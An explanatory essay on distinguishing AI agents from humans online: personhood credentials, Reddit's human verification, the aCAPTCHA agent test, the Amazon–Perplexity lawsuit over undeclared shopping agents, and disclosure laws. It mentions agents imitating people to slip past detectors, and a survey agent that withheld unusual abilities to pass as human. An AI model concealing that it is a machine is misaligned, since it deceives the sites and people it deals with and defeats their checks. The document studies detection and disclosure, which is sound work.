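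How much lending matters depends on the price of a credential compared with what an operator can earn from it. If people sold personhood credentials for $20 each, a bot operator who earns $1.45 per survey after costs, as Westwood's estimates imply, would need 14 surveys to recover the price. If the survey company banned the credential before then, the operator would lose money. A scalper who can make $200 from one concert ticket would recover the price with the first sale. The limit of one credential per person would still help, because buying 1,000 sets of tickets would require credentials from 1,000 people.

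### Reddit's check for suspicious accounts

A website can ask for these credentials only when a visitor's behaviour seems automated. Security engineers call this step-up verification. PPC Land reports that Reddit announced such a system on March 25, 2026, in a post called "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)".

Reddit gives accounts that use automation in permitted ways an "[App]" label so that other users can recognise them, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*. If an unlabelled account shows signs of automation, Reddit may ask its owner to prove that they are human. These signs include unusually fast posting, according to Shopifreaks' *Reddit launches human verification for suspected bot accounts* (2026). Reddit was already removing an average of 100,000 bot and spam accounts a day before it introduced these checks.

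Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that Reddit would begin with passkeys and Face ID, and might restrict accounts that failed the check. The stated aim was to confirm that a person was behind an account without finding out who. Huffman expected that most users would never be asked to verify. Reddit was also considering World ID, which Huffman praised for separating identity from account information, and would use government identity documents only as a last resort.

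The main benefit of step-up verification is that a false alarm does less harm. In the previous section's example, the ticket shop's detector wrongly flagged 9,800 people. If the shop asked everyone it had flagged for a passkey and 98 percent of those 9,800 managed to use one, it would turn away only about 200 of them. With fewer people turned away by mistake, the shop could also flag visitors at a lower level of suspicion.

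But the passkey can't stop agents that the detector never flagged. In that example, the detector missed 1,000 agents, and 12,700 once they imitated people better. The flagged agents could also get through if their owners were available to touch the sensor, which would be easy for someone running one agent at home but slow for someone running 10,000.

### A test that people fail

Some websites, such as Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, have the opposite problem, because they want to admit agents and keep people out. Xu and colleagues note that Moltbook doesn't check whether its members are agents. Earlier tests meant to admit only agents set a calculation that would take a person too long. A ten-line script could also do it, so passing showed only that the visitor was some kind of program.

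Xu and colleagues designed aCAPTCHA to separate agents from both people and simple scripts. The visitor receives a technical story in three parts, each with a question, and has 15 seconds to send each answer to the server. Later parts refer to earlier ones and may overturn their conclusions. To pass, a visitor has to act on the web, reason about the text and remember the earlier parts. A fixed script fails because it can't understand the story, and a language model without tools fails because it can't send the answers. A person can do everything the test requires, but not within the 15-second limit.

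The researchers estimated the minimum time a person would need from published reading and typing speeds:

T ≥ L/5 + 0.35 + A/0.9

T is the time in seconds, L is the length of the text, and A is the length of the answer. Both lengths are in tokens, the pieces of words that language models process. People read about five tokens a second, take at least 0.35 seconds to choose a response, and type about 0.9 tokens a second. An average part of the story has 682 tokens, or roughly 500 words. To read it and type a ten-token answer, a person would need at least 136 + 0.35 + 11 seconds, or about 148 seconds. Claude Code, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, took a median of 7.1 seconds.

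The researchers simulated 500 human attempts rather than testing real people, and the median simulated time was about 250 seconds. A person who read the question first and skimmed the story could finish faster than the supposed minimum, but probably couldn't find and type the answer in 15 seconds. The gap is so large that the conclusion about people would hold even if the estimate were quite inaccurate.

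The evidence that agents pass is weaker. Claude Code stayed within the time limit in 18 of 20 sessions, which Xu and colleagues report as a pass rate of 90 percent. But a wrong answer also ended a session, and the agent attempted only 47 of the 60 possible rounds. A session that ended early lost at most two rounds, so at least seven sessions ended early. The agent therefore passed at most 13 of the 20 sessions, or 65 percent.

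Even a perfect version of this test couldn't show that a person is present, because an agent that can answer in seven seconds can also wait two and a half minutes. A person who needs two and a half minutes can't answer in seven seconds, so a fast, correct answer is strong evidence of a machine, but a slow or wrong one is hardly evidence of a person. Westwood's survey agent used this difference when it declined to demonstrate abilities that few people have.

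Xu and colleagues expect their test to become more reliable as models get faster, because human reading speed won't change much. That seems right for agents that try to be recognised as agents, but the test doesn't help the ticket shop detect agents that pose as human customers. A person could also have an agent take the test and then continue the session themselves, so passing doesn't rule out a person being present later in the session.

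### May an agent present itself as its user?

Suppose a customer logs in to the ticket shop and asks an agent in the browser to buy two seats. The agent uses the customer's laptop, account and payment card, so unless it declares itself, the shop's records will show only an order by the customer. Amazon and Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser, are in a dispute mainly about whether such an agent has to declare itself.

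Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional agent called the Assistant, which sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions from them. Perplexity could have used Comet's user-agent string, the short text that a browser sends to identify itself, to show when the Assistant was active, but chose not to. Amazon and Perplexity disagree about whether Perplexity deliberately changed the string after Amazon first blocked the Assistant.

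Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store. On October 31, 2025, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) accused Perplexity of refusing to operate transparently and told it to stop, in *Demand to Cease and Desist*. Amazon sued in November.

Amazon argues that a business should be able to decide whom it deals with. In a public statement, it compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it said operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It also complained that Comet gave its customers a worse shopping experience and raised concerns about the security of their data. In court, it argued that Perplexity was responsible for the Assistant's actions because Perplexity's servers directed them.

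Perplexity argues that the customer is the one shopping and has a right to use an assistant. CX Dive quotes Perplexity's complaint that Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor". Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reports that Perplexity also said users' Amazon passwords stayed on their own devices and that Amazon was really protecting its advertising. In court, Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout.

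Neither comparison fits very well. A delivery app takes orders through its own service, whereas the Assistant works inside the customer's existing Amazon account. Safari fills in details the user has saved, but it doesn't compare products or decide what to click next.

The disagreement is hard to settle because a label that identifies an agent also makes it easy to block. Amazon would have used the user-agent string to keep the Assistant out. Amazon also sells its own AI agents, so it has a commercial reason to exclude a competitor's. Agent makers would have less reason to avoid the label if websites promised to admit agents that used it, but those websites would then lose some control over their stores.

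### What the courts have decided so far

The case has mostly concerned the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against hacking. On March 9, 2026, a federal judge in California found strong evidence that Perplexity had broken this law and a similar California law. The judge ordered the company to stop its agents from using Amazon and to destroy the data they had collected (Jones Day, 2026). Perplexity appealed, and the appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case.

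On August 4, a three-judge panel cancelled the order. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, wrote that Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had "accessed" its computers, as the hacking law requires. Comet runs on the user's computer, and Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. The court regarded the user as the one accessing Amazon and the Assistant as the user's tool. The EFF, a digital rights group, had made the same argument to the court.

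The panel also worried that if using the Assistant counted as hacking by Perplexity, customers who had asked it to buy something might be guilty of helping to commit a crime. It found little evidence that the Assistant had harmed Amazon. One example of a security risk involved another company's shopping site.

The ruling is a narrow victory for Perplexity. Smith stressed that it did not create general rules for AI agents, and that the outcome could change if Perplexity turned out to have more control over the Assistant. The court did not decide whether an agent may hide that it is an agent. It also noted that Amazon can still regulate its customers through its terms of service.

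Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider, as Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports, but the court left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes Amazon's amended complaint of September 21, which relies on contract law instead of hacking law. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from its own servers. No court has decided these claims yet.

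The evening before it filed the complaint, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant. Users saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon had asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, and Meta had declined. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta said at Muse's launch that the agent can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them.

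Contract law lets websites forbid undeclared agents, but they still have to detect them, since a customer who uses one may not say so. The ruling therefore makes technical detection more important to sites that want to keep agents out. When the account, device and payment card all belong to a real customer, behaviour is one of the few signs left. The *FP-Agent* classifier recognised seven agents from their behaviour, including Comet, though it first had to be trained on examples of Comet.

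### What disclosure laws require

Two laws require some automated systems to identify themselves, but mainly to prevent people, rather than websites, from being misled. California's bot law, as originally passed, forbids using a bot to communicate with someone online with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity, in order to deceive them into buying something or to influence their vote. Clearly disclosing that it is a bot is enough to comply.

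Article 50 of the EU's AI Act puts a broader duty on companies that provide AI systems, which applies even if they don't intend to deceive anyone. If a system is meant to interact directly with people, its provider must design it so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

An agent that negotiates a price with a ticket seller by message could fall under the European rule, because a person reads its messages. An agent that fills in the seller's order form probably wouldn't, because only the seller's software receives the order. California's law probably wouldn't cover the order either, because the agent isn't trying to persuade anyone to buy something. That law could apply to an agent that posts fake customer reviews to sell a product.

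The law may require an agent to tell a person that it is a machine, but not to tell a website's checkout. Enforcing a law that covered both would still depend on detection, because the operators most likely to ignore it already make their agents pass as people.
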